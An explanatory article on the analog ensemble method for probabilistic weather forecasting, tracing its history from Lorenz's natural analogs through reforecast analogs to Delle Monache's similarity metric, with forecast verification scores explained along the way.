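# The analog ensemble method for probabilistic weather forecasting

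## Weather forecasts as probabilities, and how they are scored

The analog ensemble is a statistical method that turns a single computer weather forecast into a probabilistic one. For example, if the forecast predicts a wind speed of 7 m/s at a wind farm at noon tomorrow, the method produces a set of plausible speeds, from which a grid operator can estimate the chance that the wind will be below 4 m/s. In *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013) explored the method as an alternative way to produce probabilistic forecasts, which normally require a great deal of computing at weather centres.

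### One run and many runs

A numerical weather prediction (NWP) model is a computer program that uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change from an estimate of its present state. It covers a region or the globe with a grid, starts with values for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every grid point, calculates how they change over a short interval, and repeats. In the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the grid points lie about 9 km apart on each of 137 levels. One run gives one value per variable, place and time, which meteorologists call a deterministic forecast. The lead time is the time between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes. ECMWF's longest runs at this resolution reach a lead time of 15 days.

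One run is not enough because both its starting state and the model contain errors. Instruments sample the atmosphere thinly, so the starting state is only an estimate. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so two runs that begin almost alike drift apart until they show different weather. The model adds further errors because many thunderstorms, and the gusts behind a ridge, are smaller than the distance between grid points, and it can only approximate their effects. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) divides the resulting errors into recurring systematic errors and random errors. A deterministic forecast does not indicate how large either type will be on a given day.

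The usual remedy is a dynamical ensemble, which runs the model several times with altered starting states or physics. The Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting* describes the British version. Forecasters make 17 small changes to the starting state, each consistent with the uncertainty of the observations, and add the unaltered run to get 18 forecasts. Small random variations inside the model represent its imperfections. The estimated probability of an event is the fraction of ensemble members in which it occurs. For example, if six of 24 members have more than 5 mm of rain at some place, the estimated chance of that much rain is 25%.

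Counting members gives only coarse probabilities, though. With 18 members, the probability can change only in steps of about 5.6 percentage points. If the members are independent draws, an event with a true chance of 1% will be absent from all 18 about five times in six, and from all 51 of ECMWF's members about three times in five.

Adding members to an ensemble takes more computing. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, 50 altered members and one unaltered "control" run share the same model structure, so the ensemble takes roughly 51 times the computing of a single run. A centre with fixed computing capacity has to choose between more members and a finer grid, and for years the common compromise was to run one detailed deterministic forecast beside a coarser ensemble. Mylne (2025), who led the development of the Met Office's ensemble, writes that ensembles have since gone from a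 supplement to the core of operational forecasting. With an update that ECMWF (2026) announced in May, the centre stopped running its separate single forecast because the control run now duplicated it. Machine learning has also reduced the computing needed. ECMWF (2025) put into operation a 51-member ensemble from a learned model that runs more than ten times faster than the physical one and uses about a thousandth of the energy, although its grid spacing is 31 km rather than 9 km.

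### Post-processing

Even a large ensemble rarely gives probabilities that a user can trust without correction. According to *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016), ensembles are often biased, and their members often lie too close together. Many of these faults recur, so forecasters can use past forecasts and observations to estimate and remove them, a process called statistical post-processing.

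If a model's 24-hour temperature forecasts for a valley station have averaged 2 °C too warm over two winters, the simplest form of post-processing is to subtract 2 °C from tomorrow's forecast. Model Output Statistics, which Glahn and Lowry introduced in 1972, generalizes this by fitting a linear regression of the observations on the model's output and applying the equation to new forecasts. Newer methods correct the whole distribution rather than one value. Vannitsem and colleagues distinguish parametric methods, which assume a shape for the distribution (a bell curve, for instance) and fit its centre and width, from nonparametric methods, which assume no shape. They classify analog methods as nonparametric.

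All of these methods rely on the model continuing to make the kinds of errors it made in the archive. Forecasting centres often upgrade their models, which can change those errors. But Vannitsem and colleagues cite evidence that post-processing still improves accuracy however sophisticated the model is, and they want every operational forecasting system to include it.

### Reliability and sharpness

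Checking probability forecasts requires a large collection of them. If rain falls after a forecast gave it a 10% chance, that forecast may still have been good. Over all the occasions with a 10% forecast, though, rain should fall on about one in ten. This agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies is called reliability, or calibration. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability, and the points for a reliable system lie along the diagonal.

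A forecast can be reliable and still nearly useless, as when a forecaster issues the long-run frequency of rain every day. Forecasts are also judged on sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. A forecast of 6 to 8 m/s is sharper than one of 2 to 12 m/s. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, not on the observed weather, and it is useful only if the forecast is also reliable. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) therefore aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

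The standard way to check an ensemble's reliability is the rank histogram. The forecaster sorts the n members from lowest to highest, which creates n + 1 slots, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest, and counts how often the observation falls in each slot over many forecasts. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, it is equally likely to land in any slot, and the histogram is flat. A U shape usually means that the members are too close together, so the observation falls outside their range too often. A dome usually means that they are too spread out, and a slope means bias.

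The observation lands in one of the two end slots when it falls outside the range of the ensemble. With 21 members there are 22 slots, so this should happen 2 times in 22, or about 9.1% of the time, even if the ensemble is perfectly reliable. The missing rate error is the observed frequency of these misses minus the expected frequency. If the observation falls outside all 21 members in 15% of cases, the missing rate error is 5.9 percentage points. A negative value means that the ensemble is too wide. Subtracting the expected frequency makes ensembles of different sizes comparable, since a reliable 51-member ensemble misses the observation only 2 times in 52, or about 3.8% of the time.

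The other common check compares spread with error. Spread is the standard deviation of the members, and it ought to match the typical error of their average, the ensemble mean. The match is not quite one to one. Suppose the observation and the n members are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The observation scatters around the distribution's centre with variance σ². The ensemble mean scatters around the same centre with variance σ²/n, because it averages only n draws. Its squared error against the observation is therefore σ²(1 + 1/n) on average, which gives the spread-error relation:

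average squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × average ensemble variance

For 21 members, the root-mean-square error should exceed the spread by about 2.4%.

Even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between its daily spread and its error, as Whitaker and Loughe (1998) explain in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*. The spread describes a whole distribution, while the error comes from a single draw, which can land near the centre by chance even when the distribution is wide. Whitaker and Loughe expect a stronger correlation where spread varies a lot from day to day, and they expect spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or small. A fairer test than the daily correlation is to group many forecasts by their spread and compare spread with error in each group.

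Both checks can mislead. Bias increases the error, so an ensemble with the correct spread can look too narrow. For example, a large ensemble with a correct spread of 2 m/s and a constant bias of 1 m/s has a root-mean-square error of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 m/s. A flat rank histogram can make an unreliable ensemble look reliable, as Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). In his example, the forecasts are too high in some situations, too low in others and too wide in the rest, and together these faults produce a flat histogram.

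Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, sharpened the warning. As far as means and variances go, they note, reliability requires three matches:

- The members have the same long-run mean as the true weather.
- The members have the same long-run variance as the true weather.
- Any two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the truth.

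The spread-error relation can hold exactly while the variance and the correlation are both wrong, because the two errors cancel. If the members and the truth follow a joint normal distribution, the rank histogram can also be flat in this case. A centre that adjusts its ensemble to improve these diagnostics may therefore make its forecasts worse. An ensemble that fails these checks after the forecaster has allowed for bias and observation errors has a faulty distribution, but passing them does not show that the distribution is correct.

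### Scores for a whole distribution

To rank two forecasting methods, researchers want one number that falls when a forecast becomes sharper and rises when it becomes less reliable. The most common choice for quantities such as wind speed and temperature is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over such draws. E|X − y| is the average distance between the forecast and the observation. ½ E|X − X′| is half the average distance between two draws, and subtracting it reduces the penalty for spread that reflects real uncertainty.

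Suppose a two-member ensemble forecasts winds of 4 and 8 m/s, and the observed wind is 5 m/s. The members' absolute errors are 1 and 3 m/s, which average 2 m/s. Two draws from the ensemble can be 4 and 4, 4 and 8, 8 and 4, or 8 and 8. Their differences are 0, 4, 4 and 0 m/s, which also average 2 m/s. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, or 2 − 1 = 1 m/s.

The CRPS has the same unit as the observation, here m/s. A single forecast has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is the absolute error, which puts deterministic and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale. In the example, a deterministic forecast of 6 m/s, the mean of the two members, would also have scored 1 m/s. But the ensemble scores 1 m/s for any observation between 4 and 8 m/s, while the single forecast scores between 0 and 2 m/s, depending on the observation. For an observation of 9 m/s, the ensemble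 scores 2 m/s and the single forecast 3 m/s.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by issuing the distribution they believe. Under a score without this property, a forecaster may be able to improve their expected score by issuing a different distribution, such as one narrower than the evidence supports.

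The size of the ensemble also affects the CRPS. The calculation above pairs each member with itself as well as with the others, and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, notes that this version is biased for small ensembles and favours overconfident ones. A "fair" version counts only pairs of different members. In the example, the average difference then becomes 4 m/s, half of it is 2 m/s, and the score drops from 1 m/s to 0. The correction is smaller for larger ensembles. With 21 members, it enlarges the subtracted part by only 5%. The fair version requires the members to be independent draws, and Roberts shows that post-processing can violate this condition by adjusting each member in light of the others. CRPS values from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

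Two more scores apply to yes-or-no events, such as wind above 10 m/s. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The CRPS equals the Brier score integrated over all possible thresholds. The ROC skill score measures how well the probabilities separate events from non-events. For each probability at which a user might act, the ROC curve plots the share of events that would have had a warning against the share of non-events that would have had a false alarm. The score is twice the area under this curve minus 1, so 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect separation.

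In an example from ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, forecasts of unusually cool weather in Europe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.859 for days 5 to 11 and 0.593 for days 19 to 32, or skill scores of about 0.72 and 0.19. Halving every probability would not change these figures, because the forecasts would stay in the same order. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* therefore recommends using the ROC curve alongside the reliability diagram.

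The analog ensemble needs only one deterministic forecast for today, together with an archive of past forecasts from the same model and the observations that followed them. It finds the past forecasts most similar to today's and treats the corresponding observations as a sample of possible outcomes.

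## From matching weather maps to matching past forecasts, 1969 to 2006

The oldest way to forecast from analogs needs no weather model. A forecaster searches the record for a day whose weather map looked like today's and takes the weather that followed as the forecast. Meteorologists call this kind of match, a past state of the real atmosphere, a natural analog. Good natural analogs are extremely rare, so the analog ensemble uses past forecasts instead.

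### Lorenz's search for look-alike maps

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used natural analogs, pairs of observed atmospheric states that resemble each other, to measure how fast small differences in the state of the atmosphere grow. That rate limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, because the estimate of today's weather always contains some error. Other researchers had measured it by running a model twice from slightly different starting states, but their results might have reflected the model more than the atmosphere. Lorenz used only observations. He treated one state in each pair as the other plus a small error, then compared the weather that followed each to see how the error grew.

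*An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan* (Dockery, 1972), a thesis that Lorenz supervised, describes the search. Lorenz used twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere from 1963 to 1967 at three pressure levels. Each map showed the height at which the air pressure falls to a certain value, a standard way to show the large-scale flow. He compared more than 400,000 pairs of states that came from different years but fell within a month of each other on the calendar, and took the root-mean-square difference in height as the error.

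He found many mediocre matches and no good ones. Even the closest pair differed by more than half the average difference over all pairs. The closest pairs drifted apart by nearly 10% a day, so their differences would double in about eight days. But these differences were already large, and large differences grow more slowly, because two states that have drifted apart end up only about as different as two states picked at random. To estimate how a truly small error would grow, Lorenz assumed a growth law with a quadratic term:

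dE/dt = aE − bE²

Here E is the size of the error, and a and b are constants. While E is tiny, the second term hardly matters and the error grows at a relative rate of a. Growth stops when E reaches a/b. At half that size, the relative rate is a/2. Extrapolating to small errors gave a doubling time of 2.5 days.

That figure depends on the assumed law, which no pair in the data was close enough to test. Shen and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, that the historical record was too short to contain close analogs and that Lorenz brought in the quadratic hypothesis to make up for that. Models of the global atmosphere gave some independent support, favouring doubling times of two to four days, as Lorenz (1975) reported in *Climatic Predictability*.

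Lorenz also estimated from his data that finding two maps only half as different as the average pair would take 140 years of maps. Such a pair would still be a poor match, and in 1972 the upper-air record went back little more than 25 years.

Dockery looked for better matches in a laboratory. He used photographs of water in a rotating pan, heated at the rim and cooled at the centre. The water develops a jet and waves like those of the upper atmosphere. A pan has no mountains or oceans, so he could also rotate one photograph against another when looking for a match. With about 100 photographs he again found many mediocre analogs and no good ones, and rotating the photographs did not help. His smallest errors doubled in 6.6 "days", or rotations of the pan. Under the quadratic hypothesis, the estimate fell to 1.7 days.

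### Matching a smaller area

Lorenz had required a match over a whole hemisphere, but a 12-hour forecast for West Virginia does not depend on the weather over Siberia. In 1989 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool therefore looked for matches only within about 900 km of the place of interest. Weather from farther away would have to travel faster than 75 km/h to arrive within 12 hours.

He tested the idea on the 500-hPa height, the altitude (about 5.5 km) at which the pressure is 500 hPa. Using a 15-year record, he made 3,000 winter forecasts, each 12 hours ahead, for a point over West Virginia. He compared them with persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. An analog had to be within about 40 metres of the current map to beat persistence, and almost every case had one that close. The average mismatch was 33 metres, and in a few percent of the matches it was as small as the observational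 error.

When he averaged the forecasts from the five best analogs, the root-mean-square error over the eastern United States was 52 metres. The correlation between the forecast and observed departures from normal was 0.95, but this overstates the method's skill because the height 12 hours from now usually resembles the height now. The correlation between the forecast and observed changes in height, a harder test, was 0.77.

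Van den Dool forecast each of 25 grid points, spread over an area about 2,000 km across, from its own analogs. The analogs for neighbouring points could come from different dates, but the forecasts still formed a plausible weather map. He could then search for matches to this 12-hour forecast map and forecast another 12 hours ahead. The method's advantage over persistence was larger at 24 hours than at 12.

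He also found that the spread of the analog forecasts was an excellent predictor of their skill. The forecast was usually good when the past situations had developed in similar ways and usually poor when they had diverged. He noted that there were normally several good analogs, which made them well suited to probabilistic forecasts. This is the basic idea of the analog ensemble, although his analogs were still observed maps rather than past forecasts.

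The small circle works only for short lead times. Over several days, weather can arrive from thousands of kilometres away, so a direct match has to cover a much larger area.

### Why a hemispheric match takes 10³⁰ years

In 1994 van den Dool worked out how long a record is needed to find a match of a given closeness over an area of a given size. Finding two observed maps that agree within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take a record about 10³⁰ years long.

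The figure is so large because the required record grows exponentially with the number of independent features in the map, or its degrees of freedom. If a past map has a 1 in 10 chance of matching today's in any one feature, and the features vary independently, the chance that it matches in all N of them is (1/10)ᴺ. A forecaster therefore has to search about 10ᴺ independent maps to find one match, which is 1,000 maps for three features and 10 billion for ten. A map of a small region has few independent features, but a map of a hemisphere has many, because the weather in distant places such as Japan and France is only weakly related on the same day.

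Cecconi and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, connect the problem to Kac's lemma, a general result that the average time a system takes to return to a set of states is inversely proportional to the share of time it spends there. If a good match means a difference smaller than ε in each of N independent features, that share shrinks roughly as εᴺ, so the average wait grows as (1/ε)ᴺ. Halving the permitted difference multiplies the wait by 2ᴺ, which is about a million for 20 features. The wait for a good match can therefore be far longer than the 140 years Lorenz estimated for a rough one. The lemma also implies a longer wait for rare states than for common ones.

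Van den Dool saw two ways to work with a record of 10 to 100 years. One was to settle for a match over a small area, or in only two or three features, such as the patterns that account for most of the variation between maps. The other was to construct an analog, a weighted sum of many past maps that resembles today's map. Constructed analogs clearly did better than natural ones in at least one task, estimating surface weather in the United States from the same day's flow about 3 km up.

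### Conditioning on the forecast

By 2006, numerical models had long replaced natural analogs for everyday forecasting, but models make recurring errors, and analogs turned out to be a good way to correct them. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, Hamill and Whitaker (2006) compared a current forecast with past forecasts from the same model at the same lead time, then collected the weather observed on the dates of the best matches.

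Under this scheme the model calculates how the weather will develop, and the past cases show how far off such forecasts tend to be. The model already accounts for weather moving in from elsewhere, so a match no longer has to cover every place that weather might come from. Hamill and Whitaker argue that, to forecast for Washington, D.C., only the model's forecast for the area around Washington has to match.

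In their notation, the aim is to estimate f(xᵗ | xᶠ), the probability distribution of the true weather xᵗ given the forecast xᶠ. Suppose the archive holds s past forecasts that are practically identical to today's. The probability that the weather variable will exceed a threshold T is then the share of those cases in which it did:

P(xᵗ > T) ≈ (1/s) × Σ I(xₖ > T)

Here xₖ is the observed value that followed the kth matching forecast, and I is 1 if that value exceeds T and 0 otherwise. Forecasters can compute probabilities from a dynamical ensemble in the same way, counting model runs instead of past observations. The estimate would be exact with an unlimited archive and a stable climate.

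In *New Experimental PQPF products from CDC*, Whitaker, Hamill and Wei call this distribution the conditional climatology of the observed weather. Ordinary climatology counts how often it rains at a place in a given season, and conditional climatology counts only the days when the model's forecast was similar to today's. The calculation does not assume that the forecast is right. If 6 mm usually falls when the model predicts 10 mm, the observations collected for a 10 mm forecast will centre on 6 mm. If the model's forecasts bear no relation to the weather, the collected observations are a random sample of the season's weather, so the method reduces to ordinary climatology.

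### Reforecasts

Forecasting centres upgrade their models so often that they usually do not have a long archive from a single version. A few months of forecasts from the newest version may be enough to correct a forecast for an ordinary day, but not a forecast of heavy rain in a desert, because years may pass without a similar case.

Hamill, Whitaker and their co-workers had produced reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with one unchanged model. They used the 1998 version of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction's global model at reduced resolution, with 28 levels and output stored on a 2.5° grid (about 280 km from north to south). For every day from 1979 onwards, they ran 15 forecasts out to 15 days. One started from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state, and the other 14 from seven pairs of altered versions of it. The 2006 study used the 25 years from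 1979 to 2003, or about 137,000 runs.

Even this archive was far too small for matching all 15 forecasts over the whole globe, so they matched only the ensemble mean over a local region and, in the basic version, only its precipitation forecast. They also kept the record to a few decades, because the climate and the observing network change over longer periods.

The search had four steps:

1. Take today's ensemble-mean forecast of 24-hour precipitation at 16 points, in a 4 × 4 square with 256 km between neighbours.
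2. Compare it with the forecasts for the same points and lead time in the other 24 years, using only dates within 45 days of today's calendar date, because the model's biases change with the season. This leaves 24 × 91 = 2,184 candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by their root-mean-square difference from today's forecast over the 16 points, and keep the dates of the closest.
4. Look up the precipitation on those dates in a reconstruction of past weather with a 32 km grid, and count how many exceed the threshold at each grid point.

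Hamill and Whitaker kept the resulting probabilities only for the central 256 km square, then moved the search region by one coarse grid point and repeated the search until they had covered the country. They tried between 10 and 75 analogs, and using fewer worked better for heavy rain and short lead times. Because the precipitation data had a much finer grid than the forecasts, the method added local detail that the model could not produce, such as the effect of a mountain range on rainfall.

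### Results for rain

The comparison covered forecasts one to six days ahead for the contiguous United States. Hamill and Whitaker used the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to that of climatology. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as good as climatology scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Method | 2.5 mm, day 1 | 2.5 mm, day 3 | 2.5 mm, day 6 | 25 mm, day 1 | 25 mm, day 3 | 25 mm, day 6 |
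|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Basic analog method | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed rank analog method | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

From the second day on, climatology, the long-run frequency of rain, gave better forecasts than the raw ensemble. The analog method beat climatology at every lead time, although by the sixth day it had little skill left for heavy rain.

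The bias correction in the second row replaced each member's rainfall with the amount that holds the same rank in the observed record. In northern Mississippi in August, it raised a forecast of 30 mm to about 45 mm, because the model produced heavy rain less often than was observed. But the model was also poor at predicting which days would be wet. When the ensemble mean was about 25 mm, the observed rain averaged less than the forecast, so the correction raised forecasts that were already too high on average. The analog method avoids this error because it uses only the rain observed after similar past forecasts.

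Logistic regression did about as well as the analogs. It fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of exceeding a threshold as a function of the forecast, here the ensemble-mean precipitation and the total water vapour in the air column. It uses all 2,184 past cases, including many that look nothing like today's forecast. The analog method is more practical because it takes less computing and a single search gives the probability for any threshold, while the regression needs a new fit for each one. The large gain in the table thus came mainly from the long archive and from conditioning on the forecast, which both methods share.

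Changes to the search made smaller differences:

- **Ranks.** Light rain is more common than heavy rain, so the closest past forecasts tended to be slightly drier than today's, and the basic method gave probabilities that were too low. Matching the rank of each forecast amount within the archive largely cured this for light rain, but slightly lowered the score for 25 mm.
- **Smoothing.** Averaging the probabilities from overlapping search regions removed jumps at the borders between them and raised the scores a little.
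- **Other variables.** Adding water vapour to the match, with a weight of 30%, helped slightly, mainly for light rain in summer. Adding temperature and wind with the same weight as precipitation lowered the day-1 score for 2.5 mm from 0.40 to 0.38.
- **Search area.** For heavy rain one day ahead, the four central points worked better than all 16. Larger regions were better at longer lead times, because the model misplaced the rain further. The best-correlated rainfall lay on average about 155 km from the forecast point on day 1 and about 275 km on day 5.

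There are two reasons for caution about the scores. Hamill and Whitaker point out that the usual calculation of the Brier skill score gives wet places more weight than dry ones. In one example the national score for 25 mm in winter was about 0.27, but the local score reached that value in far less than half the country. They also drew analogs from both earlier and later years, which a forecaster cannot do, although they checked that the trend in heavy rain was too small to invalidate the comparison.

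### The cost of a frozen model

An archive of reforecasts is useful only as long as the centre keeps running the same model, but centres want to improve their models as quickly as they can. Hamill and Whitaker proposed running a frozen system with reforecasts, which needs less computing, alongside a more detailed system that is upgraded often. They also proposed making a new set of reforecasts every few years.

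The old model did well against newer ones. Whitaker and colleagues reported that in some cases the analog forecasts gained two to three days of lead time over the US ensemble then in operation. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, found that the ten-year-old model, after correction, had more skill than the uncorrected forecasts of ECMWF's 2005 model. The same correction also improved the ECMWF forecasts and put them back ahead, according to *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets* (2007), so the result is not a reason to keep an old model. The long archive mattered most for heavy rain and for temperature at longer lead times, while a small one was enough for light rain and short-range temperature.

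Forecasters also used the method. A training page from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, recommends it for judging forecasts of rare heavy rain. One analog product shows the rainfall that only 10% of the analogs exceeded.

Hamill and Whitaker's method still started from a dynamical ensemble. It needed 15 runs for today's forecast and 15 for every day in the archive, and it used the members only to calculate their mean. Their results gave some reason to use the mean. When they matched each member separately with its own past forecasts and pooled the dates, the score for 2.5 mm was about the same on day 1 but 0.07 instead of 0.09 on day 6. They suggested that averaging filters out details that nobody can predict that far ahead. They did not test analogs of a single run, an approach that would have let a centre use its computing power for one forecast with a much finer grid.

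## How the method finds similar past forecasts

Luca Delle Monache, a researcher at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), and his co-workers used the idea of matching past forecasts to improve single model runs. In *Kalman filter and analog schemes to postprocess numerical weather predictions*, Delle Monache, Nipen and colleagues (2011) sought a better deterministic forecast rather than a probabilistic one, but their formula for measuring how similar two forecasts are became the core of the analog ensemble.

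### From recent days to similar days

According to *A Beginners Introduction to the Analog Ensemble Technique* (Clemente-Harding, 2017), the idea grew out of a problem with ozone forecasts. Delle Monache was correcting forecasts one to two days ahead from several air quality models with a Kalman filter, which estimates a model's current bias and updates the estimate after each new observation. The filter improved the forecasts only up to a certain ozone level, and for rare events it could make them worse.

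The cause lies in how the filter weighs the past. In its simplest form, the update is:

new bias estimate = old estimate + K × (latest error − old estimate)

K is between 0 and 1. It is larger when the bias changes quickly and smaller when individual errors are noisy. With K = 0.3, the latest error gets 30% of the weight in the estimate, the one before it gets 21%, and the last seven days together get about 92%.

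Suppose a model forecasts ozone 5 units too low on ordinary days and 30 units too low on heavily polluted days. After a long ordinary spell, the filter adds 5 units, so the corrected forecast is still 25 units too low on the first polluted day. The filter then raises its correction to 12.5 units, leaving the second day's forecast 17.5 units too low. After another increase, the third day's forecast is about 12 units too low. If the episode ends there, the filter adds about 21 units on the next ordinary day, when the right correction is 5. High-ozone episodes in Delle Monache's data typically lasted one to three days, so the filter nearly always adjusted too late.

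Nipen, Delle Monache and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Kalman filtered analogs to improve Numerical Weather Predictions* that the bias of a wind forecast also often changes when the weather regime changes. Delle Monache therefore learned from the most similar past day, however long ago it was, because the model had probably made the same mistake then.

The 2011 work tested two ways of doing this. The first runs the Kalman filter from the least similar analog to the most similar, instead of from the oldest forecast to the newest, so the closest matches have the most influence on the bias estimate. The second drops the filter and uses a weighted average of the observations from the ten best analogs as the forecast.

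The journal article of the same title reports a test on wind speed 10 m above the ground, the standard height for wind measurements. The forecasts came from the Weather Research and Forecasting model, a widely used regional NWP model, and the observations came from 400 stations in the western United States over six months. The weighted average of observations did best, and the table shows its average improvement over each of the other methods.

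| Compared with | Centred root-mean-square error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter over analogs | 10% | 5% |
| Kalman filter over recent days | 20% | 20% |
| Subtracting the mean error of the last 7 days | 25% | 25% |
| Uncorrected model | 35% | 40% |

The centred root-mean-square error is the error that remains after removing the average bias. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the forecasts, from weakest wind to strongest, matches the order of the observations. Adding the same correction to every forecast at a station changes neither measure there, so the improvement over the raw model must come from corrections that vary from day to day with the errors. Unlike the ordinary Kalman filter and the seven-day mean, both analog methods could predict drastic changes in forecast error, for instance when the weather regime changed rapidly.

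Part of the gain probably comes from averaging. A mean of ten observations varies less than a single forecast, and smoother forecasts tend to have smaller squared errors.

The weighted average also removed almost all of the model's bias, as one would expect from a forecast that consists only of observations. The model predicts the average wind over a grid square several kilometres wide, while an anemometer measures the wind at one spot, perhaps behind a row of trees. An average of past readings from that anemometer already includes the effect of the trees.

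The test covered only one variable. A conference abstract from January 2011 gives the same percentages for hourly forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, from May to October 2009, at 500 stations in an area centred on western Colorado. An archive from those months contains no winter weather.

### Three steps, one place and one lead time

The analog ensemble uses the same search but keeps the observations separate instead of averaging them. Fanfarillo, Roozitalab and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting using Deep Generative Models*, divide the method into three steps:

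1. Compare the current forecast with the past forecasts in the archive and select the most similar ones, the analogs.
2. Look up the verifying observation for each analog.
3. Group these observations into an ensemble.

Suppose today's run predicts a wind of 7 m/s at a wind farm 15 hours from now. The program searches the 15-hour forecasts for that farm from all earlier runs and might select those of 3 March, 19 November and 20 November as the most similar. It then looks up the wind measured at the farm 15 hours after each of those runs began. These measurements are the ensemble members. The method uses the 7 m/s forecast only for the search.

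The method assumes that similar forecasts have similar errors. If the model's wind speed was 2 m/s too high on most of the selected occasions, it is probably about 2 m/s too high today. This can fail if the comparison leaves out a variable that controls the error. On a clear night, for example, cold air near the ground can cut the surface off from the wind above it. A model that handles such nights badly may predict 7 m/s both on a calm night and on a breezy afternoon, with quite different errors. A search that compares only wind speed would match these two forecasts, which is one reason to compare temperature and other variables too.

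The program then repeats the whole search independently for each lead time and place. Hu, Cervone and colleagues (2021), in *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting*, also separate the runs by starting time. For example, the 15-hour forecasts from a midnight run and a noon run describe different times of day.

One reason to keep the searches separate is that a model's errors depend on place and lead time. A model whose grid smooths out a ridge has a bias at the foot of the ridge that it does not have 50 km away. Errors also grow with lead time and vary with the time of day, which the lead time determines when runs always start at the same hour.

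The other reason is the shortage of data, which also made the search for matching hemispheric maps fail. A two-year archive with one run a day holds about 730 candidates for any one place and lead time. If each independent feature again has a 1 in 10 chance of matching, on average fewer than one candidate will match in three features. Also requiring a match at a distant place, or over the whole length of the forecast, would add features and make matches even rarer. According to Hu and colleagues, the local search and its short time window drastically reduce the degrees of freedom.

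The analog ensemble shrinks van den Dool's small circle to a single point. Hamill and Whitaker compared one variable at one time over 16 grid points, while the analog ensemble usually compares several variables at a few successive times. Fanfarillo and colleagues, for instance, predict wind speed from forecasts of wind speed, wind direction, temperature and pressure. With three successive times, this makes 12 numbers per forecast, compared with 16 in Hamill and Whitaker's basic search. Because the numbers cover several variables, a strong wind in a cold, high-pressure air mass no longer matches an equally strong wind in a storm.

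Hamill and Whitaker considered only dates within 45 days of today's calendar date, whereas the analog ensemble can draw analogs from any date in the archive. A windy day in April can serve as an analog for one in October if the forecasts are similar. This gives the search more candidates, but where the model's errors depend on the season, the method relies on the predictors to tell the seasons apart.

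Searching each location independently can give neighbouring places analogs from different dates, and the ensemble members then do not form realistic maps without further work.

The search can also work without a forecast. NCAR's *Analog ensemble (AnEn)* describes a version that estimates the wind at a proposed wind farm site. The developer has perhaps one year of measurements from the site, and a historical data set that covers that year and the 20 years before it. For each hour of the 20 earlier years, the program looks for similar conditions in the year with measurements and uses the wind speeds measured at those times as the ensemble. Because there is no lead time, the program compares each hour with a window around the same hour of the day on every day of the year with measurements.

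### The similarity metric

The distance between the current forecast and a past one is:

distance = Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ) × √( Σⱼ (F_i,t+j − A_i,t′+j)² )

The outer sum runs over the predictors, i = 1 to Nᵥ, and the inner sum over successive times, j = −t̃ to t̃. The symbols are:

- **F** is the current forecast, and t is the time it is for. F_i,t+j is its value for predictor i, j time steps after t (or before t, if j is negative).
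- **A** is a past forecast for the same place and lead time, and t′ is the time it was for. The values on either side of t′ come from the same past run.
- **Nᵥ** is the number of predictors.
- **wᵢ** is the weight of predictor i, which the user sets. A predictor with a weight of 0 has no effect.
- **σᵢ** is the standard deviation of predictor i in the past forecasts.
- **t̃** is half the width of the time window, counted in time steps. The window contains 2t̃ + 1 times, so t̃ = 1 gives three.

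The formula measures dissimilarity, so a smaller result means a closer match. A distance of 0 means that the two forecasts are identical in every predictor with a positive weight, at every time in the window.

For each predictor, the program subtracts the past forecast's values from the current forecast's values, squares the differences, adds them over the window and takes the square root. The result is the Euclidean distance between the two forecasts over the window, in the predictor's own unit, such as m/s. The program then divides this distance by σᵢ to remove the unit, multiplies it by the predictor's weight and adds up the results for all predictors.

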